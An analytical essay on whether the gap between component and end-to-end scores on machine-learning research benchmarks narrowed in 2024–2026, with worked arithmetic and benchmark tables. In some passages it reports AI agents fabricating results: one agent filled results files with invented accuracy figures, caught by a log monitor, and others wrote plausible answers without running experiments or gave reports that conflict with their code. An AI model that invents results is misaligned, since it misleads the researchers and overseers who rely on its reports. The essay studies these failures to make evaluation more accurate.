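# Component scores and end-to-end scores on machine-learning research benchmarks, 2024–2026: is the gap narrowing?

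## What are component and end-to-end scores, and what would count as a narrowing gap?

A machine-learning research benchmark is a fixed set of research tasks, marked in a fixed way, used to measure how much of a machine-learning researcher's work an AI system can do. A component score covers one part of that work, such as designing an experiment or writing its code. An end-to-end score covers the whole task, from the initial research question or paper to the final result. The gap is the difference between the two, and it has usually been large. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 461 tasks from 51 conference papers. Scores on single aspects such as design or code reached 20–35%, but the systems completed only 0.5% of the experiments in full.

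It matters for forecasts of automated AI research whether that gap narrowed as models improved from 2024 to 2026. A forecaster who extrapolates component scores will expect automation sooner than one who extrapolates end-to-end scores, and the two forecasts will converge only if the gap closes.

### One task from question to result

The goal of one small EXP-Bench task is to build a speech recogniser that gets fewer than 1% of words wrong on recordings of someone saying "yes" and "no". Kon and colleagues took a public code repository, hid the four files that solve the problem, and gave an agent the rest, along with the question and a description of the method. The instructions include details such as the number of network layers and the approximate learning rate. An agent is a language model together with its harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working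 loop.

The agent first plans the experiment: it keeps the data set, the type of network and the training objective constant, specifies the layers and training settings, and measures the word error rate. The design score is the share of these design points that match the reference plan. The agent then writes the code. The reference solution has nine steps, from building the network and loading the audio, through training, to turning the network's output into words and reporting the error rate. The implementation score is the share of these steps that the agent's code covers. A separate program then runs the code on a clean machine to produce an execution score. Finally, the agent's conclusion has to agree with the expected outcome (the reference recogniser got one word wrong out of 240, or 0.42%). Each of these four parts can have its own component score, and an end-to-end score requires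 success on all four at once. The execution stages of the task are running the code, debugging it and producing results.

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no requirements like these nine steps, and each requirement is a rubric item. The grader is usually another language model, called the judge, mainly because it costs less than a human expert. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them against rubrics with 8,316 items in total. Grading one attempt took a human expert tens of hours, while the model judge cost about $66. The judge's F1 score against human grades was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and both wrongly granted and wrongly withheld passes lower the score.

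Component scores can overstate the quality of an agent's work. On the speech task, Kon and colleagues write that an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model built the network correctly. But the code they print beside this remark has a single linear layer, labelled a placeholder, where the reference has three convolutional layers. The placeholder takes 40 sound features as input and the task specifies 23, so it would not run on the specified data. Another of their worked examples is a robustness test for an object-detection system, which adds random errors to the positions of the cooperating sensors. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an evaluation script much like the original, then a second script that filled the results files with invented accuracy figures. A monitor that read the agent's logs caught the invented figures, but a grader who saw only the first script would have judged the work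 decent.

Other benchmarks start and end at different points in the research process. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, compares dozens of designs by what the agent receives, what evidence the grader sees and how the marks are combined. In ResearchGym the agent gets a working repository that contains the older methods it has to beat but not the paper's own method. AIRS-Bench provides data and evaluation scripts but no starting code. In FIRE-Bench the agent tries to rediscover a known finding without access to the original code or conclusions. In EXP-Bench the agent does not choose the research question. "End-to-end" therefore covers more of the research process on some benchmarks than on others, and on a few the end-to-end results come from a small share of the tasks. MLR-Bench has 201 tasks, for example, but its makers ran the experiments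 and the whole sequence mainly on ten of them. The overall AstaBench score is an average across 11 separate benchmarks, so a high score does not mean that any agent completed a single piece of research from start to finish.

### Three kinds of end-to-end score

The strictest measure is the full-completion rate, the share of tasks on which the judge finds every required step correct. The 0.5% in EXP-Bench is a full-completion rate. Zhang and colleagues report that on the harder end-to-end tasks in AstaBench, an agent called Panda had a mean step score of 68.2 out of 100 but completed only about 3% of the tasks. AstaBench also includes a control, Faker, that executes nothing. Faker earned partial credit for steps but completed no tasks, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

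PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, gives partial credit by using a weighted average. Each rubric is a tree. A judge passes or fails the items at the tips, each branch takes the weighted average of the items below it, and the value at the root is the replication score. The three types of items check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. A submission without a script to reproduce its results scores zero on the last two types but still earns credit for its code. The end-to-end score therefore includes part of the component score, which makes the gap look smaller than it would on a count of completed replications.

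The third kind of score measures only the outcome. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, an attempt succeeds if the agent's predictions would have won a medal against the original human entrants. On ResearchGym, a run succeeds if the agent beats the strongest baseline it can see. Zhang and colleagues report that the main agent there did so in one of 15 runs, but completed 26.5% of subtasks on average.

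These scores do not share a scale. Suppose an agent carries out eight of the nine steps in the yes/no task and produces a recogniser with an error rate below 1%, but does not report that rate. Its full-completion score is 0, its average with equal weights is 89%, and it passes an outcome test. An agent that replaces the prescribed network with a better one of its own would also pass the outcome test, but would lose rubric items for the change. Each item added to a checklist makes full completion harder but barely changes the average. A pass rate depends on the passing threshold and the number of attempts. On MLE-bench, o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of single attempts, and in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each. A 20-point rise or gap therefore means something different on each kind of score.

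People can measure the gap between component and end-to-end scores in percentage points, as a ratio, or in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate, a scale on which gains near 0% and near 100% are comparable. The choice of measure can determine whether the gap appears to widen or narrow. SciCode is a benchmark of scientific programming that breaks each main problem into subproblems. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of subproblems and 4.6% of main problems. With scientific background supplied, it solved 35.4% of subproblems and 12.3% of main problems. The gap widened from 21.4 to 23.1 percentage points, but narrowed from 5.7 to 2.9 as a ratio and from 2.0 to 1.4 in log-odds.

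### The model generations

A model generation means the leading models of one period. Dates matter because a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and later models may not share it (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

| Generation | Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) |
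| 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | July 2026 |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 | Google DeepMind | autumn 2026 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 |

The date for GPT-5.6 is the release date of its Sol version, which Gusev and Bernal Neira used. The dates for the last two models come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). The models in the original EXP-Bench study, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were released between o1 and GPT-5.

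According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic automatically passes certain Claude Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's output) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that some legitimate scientific work could also be rerouted. A Fable 5 score on research tasks involving those subjects may therefore reflect the work of both models.

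### What a valid comparison needs

Showing that the gap narrowed requires a component score and an end-to-end score on the same tasks for at least two model generations, all measured with the same harness and judge.

A change in the gap can be measured only if the tasks stay the same, but benchmark makers replace them. They usually introduce a harder version once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. Sometimes they change the tasks sooner. On FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best models scored below 2% in November 2024 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026, but they note that the later score comes from a revised set of problems. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much models improved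 at mathematics over those two years, although they clearly did improve.

The harness can change a score as much as a new model can. Kon and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku in two harnesses. In OpenHands it scored 20.6% on design, and 9.3% of the code that they executed ran properly. In IterativeAgent the order reversed, with 6.4% on design and 25.2% on execution. They observed that agents in OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, while IterativeAgent kept them working for longer. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a looser example with whole papers. Experts rejected both papers from one agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, but human reviewers judged papers from Google's ScientistTwo, which uses the same model for its coding and experiments, to be on a par with accepted conference papers. The tasks differed, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

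The evidence a judge can see matters as much as its ability. Zhang and colleagues note that in 16% of AstaBench's assessments of rubric items, the agent's written report appeared to satisfy the item but conflicted with its code or output files. A judge that read only the reports would have passed these items. Grading errors also affect the two kinds of score differently. If a judge occasionally fails an item by mistake, the average across items drops by a point or two, but each such mistake can turn a completed task into a failed one. Starace and colleagues expect automated judges to improve, which would make each year's scores more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones.

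Few data sets meet all of these conditions. The original EXP-Bench study reports both kinds of score on the same tasks, but its five models all came out within a few months of each other. In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira reviewed tests of research agents and separated those run once from those rerun on later models. They found no later results for the tests that had agents replicate machine-learning papers or compared them with human experts on AI research tasks. They give one headline score for each repeated test they list, including MLE-bench, and a rise in that score does not show whether the parts of the work improved faster or more slowly than the whole.

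## How should the gap change as models improve, by arithmetic alone?

Suppose that a research task has n steps and that an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. In this model, p is the component score and pⁿ is the full-completion rate. For a task with 12 steps, the numbers are as follows.

| Component score (p) | End-to-end score (p¹²) | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds | Per-step reliability implied by the end-to-end score |
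|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4% | 68.6 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 70% |
| 80% | 6.9% | 73.1 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 90% | 28.2% | 61.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 90% |
| 95% | 54.0% | 41.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 99% | 88.6% | 10.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 99% |

The gap in points widens at first and then closes quickly. On a 12-step task, going from 70% to 80% on the steps adds only 5.5 points to the end-to-end score, while going from 90% to 99% adds 60. In general, with n steps and a component score of p, one extra point of component score adds about n × pⁿ⁻¹ points to the end-to-end score. For 12 steps, that is a quarter of a point at p = 0.70 and almost seven points at p = 0.95. The gap peaks where the two scores rise at the same speed, at p = n^(−1/(n−1)). For 12 steps, this is 0.80, with a gap of 73 points. Longer tasks have a larger peak gap, and they reach it at a higher component score. The peak is 53 points at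 p = 0.67 for five steps, and 90 points at p = 0.92 for fifty.

A gap that widens between 2024 and 2025 and narrows by 2026 can therefore come from a steady rise in p and nothing else.

### Four measures on the same numbers

If one model generation scores 70% on the steps and a later one scores 80%, the gap widens by 4.5 points but narrows as a ratio and in log-odds, as it did on SciCode. The last column of the table shows the nth root of the end-to-end score, which is the per-step reliability that would produce that score under the formula. It equals the component score in both generations, so by this measure there is no gap in either. The end-to-end score improved by exactly as much as the better step score implies.

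As the success rate on each step approaches 100%, the log-odds gap levels off at about 2.5 (the natural logarithm of 12) rather than shrinking to zero. When errors are rare, an agent is about 12 times as likely to fail somewhere in 12 steps as to fail on any given step, so the odds of success differ by a factor of about 12.

The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose component scores rise from 95% to 99.5% while the end-to-end score rises from 54% to 80%. The difference halves, from 41 points to 19.5, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.2. But the log-odds gap grows from 2.8 to 3.9, and the implied per-step reliability, which used to match the component score, is now 98.2% against 99.5%. At 99.5% per step, the formula gives an end-to-end score of 94%, so the agent now finishes fewer tasks than its component scores would allow, even though the difference in points has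 halved.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that involve calling web services, both as single subtasks and as chains of up to 20 subtasks. The spread between the best and worst model grew from 19.8 points on single subtasks to 29.1 on the longest chains, but in log-odds it shrank from 2.1 to 1.2.

Of the four measures, implied per-step reliability is the most useful for judging whether agents got better at carrying research through, rather than just at its parts. Its weakness is that someone has to choose n, the number of steps, and rubric writers differ in how finely they divide a task. An end-to-end score of 28% implies a reliability of 81% over six steps, 90% over 12 and 95% over 24. The measure works best for following one benchmark with one rubric over time.

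### When tasks and steps differ

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which raises full completion above pⁿ. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right on half the tasks and 65% on the other half. Its component score is 80%. It completes 54% of the easier tasks and 0.6% of the harder ones, or 27% overall, about four times what the formula gives for a uniform 80%. Variation between the steps of a single task lowers full completion, but by less. If every task had six steps at 95% and six at 65%, full completion would be 5.5%.

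There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published repeated runs of the same agents on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent tends to have some tasks it nearly always completes and others it nearly always fails. As models improve, the end-to-end score on such a mix of tasks starts to rise sooner than pⁿ but approaches 100% more slowly, because models still fail the hard tasks.

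Failures can also cluster within a task, as when an agent misunderstands a paper and gets six steps wrong at once. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents (2026)* gives the limits for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂. The chance that both succeed is at most the smaller of the two rates, and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If both rates are 50%, their product is 25%, but the true chance can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Extending this reasoning to 12 steps at 95% each gives a range of 40% to 95%, compared with 54% from multiplying the rates. At 99% each, the range is only 88% to 99%, so clustering matters much less when the steps are very reliable.

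*APIFlow-Bench* provides a direct test, although its tasks are not machine-learning research. Each subtask in a chain also exists as a separate task, so Wan and colleagues could multiply the separate success rates and compare the product with what happened. For chains of two, the product was 84.3% and agents passed 84.4%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4% and they passed 74.4%. (Both figures leave out two groups of tasks containing many chains that no model passed.)

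Part of that 33-point excess comes from the grading. The grader checks only the final answer, the final state of the system and the earlier steps on which later ones depend. Successful runs on the longest chains typically made 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the agents were not doing all 20 subtasks that the product assumes. The rest of the excess probably reflects correlated success. Failures were concentrated. In 169 of the 219 failed runs on these chains, the agent put the system into the right state but then returned a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those 169 runs came from just two of the nine simulated settings. The result is good evidence against simply multiplying step scores, but a research benchmark that requires every step would probably show a smaller excess.

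### Errors that an agent can repair

In the formula, every error is final, but in practice an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If it gets 80% of steps right at the first attempt and repairs half of its mistakes, 90% of steps end up correct, and full completion over 12 steps rises from 7% to 28%. If it repairs three-quarters of them, full completion reaches 54%. Better repair alone can therefore narrow the gap a lot if the component score measures first attempts, because that score stays at 80%. If the judge sees only the repaired code, the component score rises too, and the formula applies to the higher figure.

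*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which an unrepaired error does damage over time. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if recovery is impossible, and about 60% do if the chance of recovery is 25% per step. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to show how much survival depends on recovery.

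How often agents recover from errors has to be measured, and older systems have a poor record. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them on general question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run that an agent rescued. It does show that agents often failed to recover because they overlooked evidence they already had.

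At the other extreme, error correction can make the arithmetic of long chains almost irrelevant. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors (2025)* describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million moves without a mistake. Without correction, even a 50% chance of such a run would require an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it led by enough votes. Voting works well here because each move has a single right answer that independent samples can agree on, which is seldom true of choosing a control condition for an experiment.

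### One weak stage, and scores near the ceiling

A high average across steps can hide a weak step that limits the end-to-end score. Suppose an agent gets 11 steps right 99% of the time and the twelfth, say getting the full training run to finish, 30% of the time. The average is 93%, but the agent completes only 27% of tasks. Raising the eleven good steps to 99.9% lifts full completion only to 30%, the most it can reach unless the weak step improves. Raising the weak step to 90% instead lifts full completion to 81%, while the component average rises by just five points. When one step limits the whole in this way, the end-to-end score can stay flat for a model generation in which most component scores improve, then jump in the next if that step improves.

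A saturated component score can hide real progress. A rise from 98% to 99.5% looks like noise, but over 12 steps it raises full completion from 78% to 94%. The component score has little room left to rise, so further progress on the whole task must narrow the gap in points. Judging errors alone can also produce a gap. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of correct steps, a perfect agent will score 98% on components and 78% on full completion of a 12-step task.

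### Long tasks and the half-life account

The same arithmetic applies to the length of a task. METR's 2025 study measured how often AI agents completed 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and how long people took to do them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that the results can be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent's success rate would then halve each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of T would complete a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T).

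The half-life model is the pⁿ formula without the need to choose n. It predicts the same success rate for an hour-long task whether the task is divided into six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The model also predicts how the gap changes as the half-life grows. If an hour-long task is divided into twelve five-minute parts, an agent with a 15-minute half-life completes 79% of the parts and 6% of the whole tasks, which is close to the widest possible gap. After one doubling of the half-life, the figures are 89% and 25%. After three doublings, they are 97% and 71%, and the gap has fallen from 73 points to 26.

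The account also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the noise. He compared the curves visually and left a formal statistical test to others.

Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate after others did such an analysis, and in February 2026 accepted a curve with a second parameter, k, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. This parameter describes how the failure rate changes as the task continues. The rate is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is lower. Values for the AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the value for human workers was 0.37. With k = 0.6, an agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its half-life, compared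 with 25% under a constant rate. But it would be less reliable on short tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time would be under a thousandth of its half-life, compared with about one-seventieth under a constant rate. METR's curve fits the data about equally well but puts the 99% length about 20 times higher, so Ord regards any estimate at that level of reliability as deeply uncertain.

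Zhao showed in November 2026 that these curves cannot settle the question, for the same reason that success on a mixture of easy and hard tasks exceeds pⁿ. If each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, the hard tasks drop out of the successes early and the average rate appears to decline. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.) Running each task more than once helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length. If the tasks are all equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. That rises to half the time if the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

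Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data release, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. When the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. These results rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks. A constant rate is still a fair baseline for tasks near an agent's half-life, but a poor guide to very high reliability.

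### Small gains in reliability, large gains in length

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps an agent can complete at a given overall success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. For a 50% overall success rate, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. If component scores rose from 99% to 99.9%, the benchmark would look nearly saturated, but the agent could complete tasks ten times as long.

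The derivation assumes constant reliability and no self-correction. In the paper's test of whether models behave this way, each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best open model tested, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. With a constant 99% reliability per turn, accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

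Reliability fell as the runs went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to vary the share of wrong totals, and accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share rose. Larger models had the same problem, but the accuracy of Qwen3 versions trained to reason before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The spread of reasoning models in 2024–2026 may therefore have improved performance on long tasks by more than their single-step scores would suggest.

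In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Under the formula, those figures correspond to per-step reliabilities of 99.990% and 99.948%. This difference of 0.04 points would probably not show up on a benchmark that scored the steps separately, but it accounts for a fivefold difference in the number of steps completed. Addition is much simpler than research, where steps vary in kind and mistakes are harder to recognise.

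### Removing functions from a paper's code

AutoExperiment comes closer to a test of the formula on machine-learning research. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) gave agents a research paper, its code with some functions removed, and the command that runs the experiment. The agent had to write the missing functions, run the experiment in an isolated environment and reproduce the paper's results. The number of functions removed, n, sets the difficulty, from running existing code when none are missing to replicating the work from scratch when all are. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and presented the benchmark at the ICLR 2026 conference.

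If a model succeeded or failed independently on each missing function, its success rate with two functions removed would be the square of its rate with one removed. Each row below shows one model.

| Success with one function removed | Square of that rate | Success with two functions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

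In all four cases, the two-function success rate was no higher than the square of the one-function rate, and for the weakest model it was well below. This is surprising, because two things should push the two-function rate above the square. Some papers are easier than others, and both versions share some work, such as understanding the paper and getting the experiment to run. Squaring the one-function rate counts the risk of failing at that shared work twice.

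Several features of the design could account for the steeper fall. Agents had the same budget however many functions were missing. Two missing functions may also have to work together, so an agent that could restore either one with the other in place can still fail when both are missing. The number of test cases per task rises from 6 to 11.6 as Kim and colleagues remove more code, which gives a submission more ways to fail. The mix of papers also changes. One paper with 33 removable functions supplies 39% of the possible tasks with one function missing and 86% of those with five, because five functions can be chosen from 33 in so many ways.

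Success was negligible when five functions were missing, but this does little to test the formula, which gives under 1% for even the best of these models. They restored single functions so rarely that their success rates on longer tasks would all be low and hard to tell apart. If a later model restored single functions 90% of the time, the formula would give 81% for two and 59% for five.

The benchmark also gives a sense of how much repairing errors helps. A fixed harness, in which the agent follows a set sequence and cannot react to what happens when its code runs, reproduced the results in 8.3% of cases. A harness that let the agent run code, see the errors and debug reached 35.3%, equivalent to rescuing about three in ten of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. Under the formula, raising single-function success by the same factor, about 4.25, would raise two-function success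 by a factor of about 18.

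## Where step scores and full completion are both reported, which rose faster?

EXP-Bench and AstaBench, for its end-to-end tasks, both report an average step score and a count of fully completed tasks. The EXP-Bench results cover one generation of models, so they give a starting point but no trend. AstaBench allows a better comparison because it tested models from 2024 and 2025 in the same harness, and its public leaderboard has gained entries since.

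### EXP-Bench at the start of 2025

Before grading an attempt, Kon and colleagues have a monitor check the agent's log. It rejects the attempt if the agent opened the source paper, switched to another version of the repository, or used made-up data instead of running the experiment. OpenAI's o3-mini then grades the design, the code and the conclusion. The 461 tasks have 12,737 requirements, about 28 per task. Because running the code took a long time, Kon and colleagues ran it for only some of the attempts that passed the monitor, from 56 for Amazon's Nova Pro to 420 for o3-mini.

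These are the results in the OpenHands harness, in percent.

| Model | Design | Code | Conclusion | Code runs | Code correct and runs | Design, code and conclusion all correct | All correct and code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Nova Pro | 18.2 | 19.5 | 15.7 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
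| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The headline full-completion rate of 0.5%, from o3-mini, is about two experiments out of 420, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.4% is one out of 235. These are too few to rank the two models on full completion. The comparison still shows that a component score can be much higher without a higher completion rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced correct, working code about five times as often as o3-mini but completed no more experiments, partly because its conclusions were worse.

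The last column also covers fewer tasks than the others, so its percentages can be higher even though its test is stricter. On the reinforcement-learning tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got everything right 2.0% of the time, and 3.0% of the time when its code also had to run. The second figure is higher because Kon and colleagues calculated it from only the attempts they executed.

On the executed attempts, the average score fell as criteria were added one at a time. It was 20.6% with only the monitor's check, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, 0.4% when the code also had to be correct, and 0.2% when the code also had to run. Requiring correct code caused the largest proportional drop, by a factor of nine. Requiring the code to run then halved the score, but few attempts were left to rule out by that point.

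Multiplying the step scores would predict even fewer complete experiments. An agent with about a 20% chance of meeting each of 28 independent requirements would almost never meet all of them, yet o3-mini had a correct design, code and conclusion on about six tasks. Its successes must be concentrated in a few tasks it could do from start to finish. At this level of ability, the full-completion rate mostly measures how many easy tasks the benchmark contains.

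The newest model in these results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025. If later agents were run on the same tasks, the limit of 40 minutes per task could hold them back, since some of them work on a research task for hours.

### AstaBench's research tasks

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on 11 benchmarks of scientific work. Four of the benchmarks form a rough scale from writing code to carrying out a research project.

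DS-1000 has 900 test problems in which the agent completes a short piece of data-science code, and a program runs the code to check it. SUPER-Expert has 45 tasks in which the agent downloads the code repository for a machine-learning paper, installs what it needs, runs an experiment and reports the numbers, which have to match a hired expert's. The repositories have little documentation. CORE-Bench-Hard has 37 tasks in which the agent reproduces a published analysis from its code and data, without the script that runs it. Only 11 of these tasks come from computer science, and the rest come from medicine and the social sciences.

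E2E-Bench-Hard has 40 test tasks that each cover a whole research project. HypER, a program that finds research trends in highly cited papers on language processing, proposed the experiments, and human experts fixed or discarded the infeasible ones. One task asks the agent to build a system that recognises emotions in dialogue by choosing relevant facts from two databases of common-sense knowledge. The agent must compare this system with ones that use a fixed set of facts, measure accuracy over several runs, test whether the difference is statistically significant, and write a report. The instructions specify the hypothesis, comparison groups and measurements, so the tasks only weakly test whether an agent can choose a research question and design a study. A companion set, E2E-Bench, has 40 simpler tasks.

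Each task on E2E-Bench-Hard has between 8 and 17 scored rubric items, averaging 12.7. For each item, the judge separately marks the agent's report, its code and its other output files (such as data sets and results) as meeting the requirement, failing it or giving no evidence either way. The item passes only if at least one of the three meets the requirement and none fails it. A person who checked 50 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 92% of them. In some of the errors, the judge was too generous, for example when a report mentioned a requirement only vaguely.

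### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same harness

Bragg and colleagues ran both models in ReAct, a minimal harness. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, the harness adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches 100 steps. Most models averaged fewer than 12 steps. The prompt is general and was not written for AstaBench. With the tasks and harness fixed, the scores changed as follows.

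| Test | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 43.7% | 78.0% | +34.3 | +1.5 |
| SUPER-Expert | 5.9% | 41.1% | +35.2 | +2.4 |
| CORE-Bench-Hard | 5.4% | 45.9% | +40.5 | +2.7 |
| E2E-Bench-Hard | 1.4% | 42.1% | +40.7 | +3.9 |

In percentage points, all four scores rose by similar amounts. E2E-Bench-Hard gained 6.4 points more than DS-1000, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. In log-odds, the gains are larger for tasks closer to a whole project, and the difference between DS-1000 and E2E-Bench-Hard is too large to be noise. Even if GPT-4o's true score on E2E-Bench-Hard was at the top of its 95% range (3.3%) and GPT-5's was at the bottom (30.7%), the log-odds gain would be 2.6, compared with at most 1.8 on DS-1000. The results for SUPER-Expert and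 CORE-Bench-Hard would not hold under the same worst-case assumptions, because both benchmarks have few tasks.

This is the best-matched comparison of the two generations, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of the gap. DS-1000 is a separate set of coding problems, so its score is only a proxy for the coding part of research. The 42.1% on E2E-Bench-Hard is an average over rubric items, and Bragg and colleagues do not give a full-completion rate for either model in ReAct. If GPT-5 had a 42.1% chance of meeting each of 12.7 independent items, it would complete about one task in 60,000.

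Some of the rise from the starting figure of 1.4% probably reflects more complete submissions rather than better research. Faker, the control agent that makes up its results, scored 25.4% on E2E-Bench-Hard using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The same model scored 14.8% when it attempted the tasks in ReAct. An agent that attempts the tasks can therefore score lower than one that makes up its results if it fails to deliver a full set of files. GPT-5 scored 17 points higher than Faker.

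Two models from April 2025 fill in part of the path between GPT-4o and GPT-5. All four ran in ReAct.

| Model | DS-1000 | E2E-Bench-Hard | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 1.4% | 42.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.0% | 14.8% | 52.2 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 74.9% | 21.0% | 53.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 42.1% | 35.9 | 1.6 |

The gap in points between step scores and full completion widened and then narrowed, as it does when a task's completion rate is calculated by multiplying the success rates of its steps. Scores on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, rose by 31 points from GPT-4o to o3 but by only 3 from o3 to GPT-5, while scores on E2E-Bench-Hard rose by about 20 points each time.

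The late jump from o3 to GPT-5 is less certain than it looks in the table, because GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on the simpler E2E-Bench tasks (30.0% against 34.9%). Averaged over both sets of tasks, GPT-5 scored 36.1% and o3 scored 28.0%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4o averaged 1.5%, so the end-to-end average rose by 34.6 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, almost the same as the rise in the coding score. The gap between the coding score and this average therefore stayed at 42 points, though it fell from 3.9 to 1.8 in log-odds.

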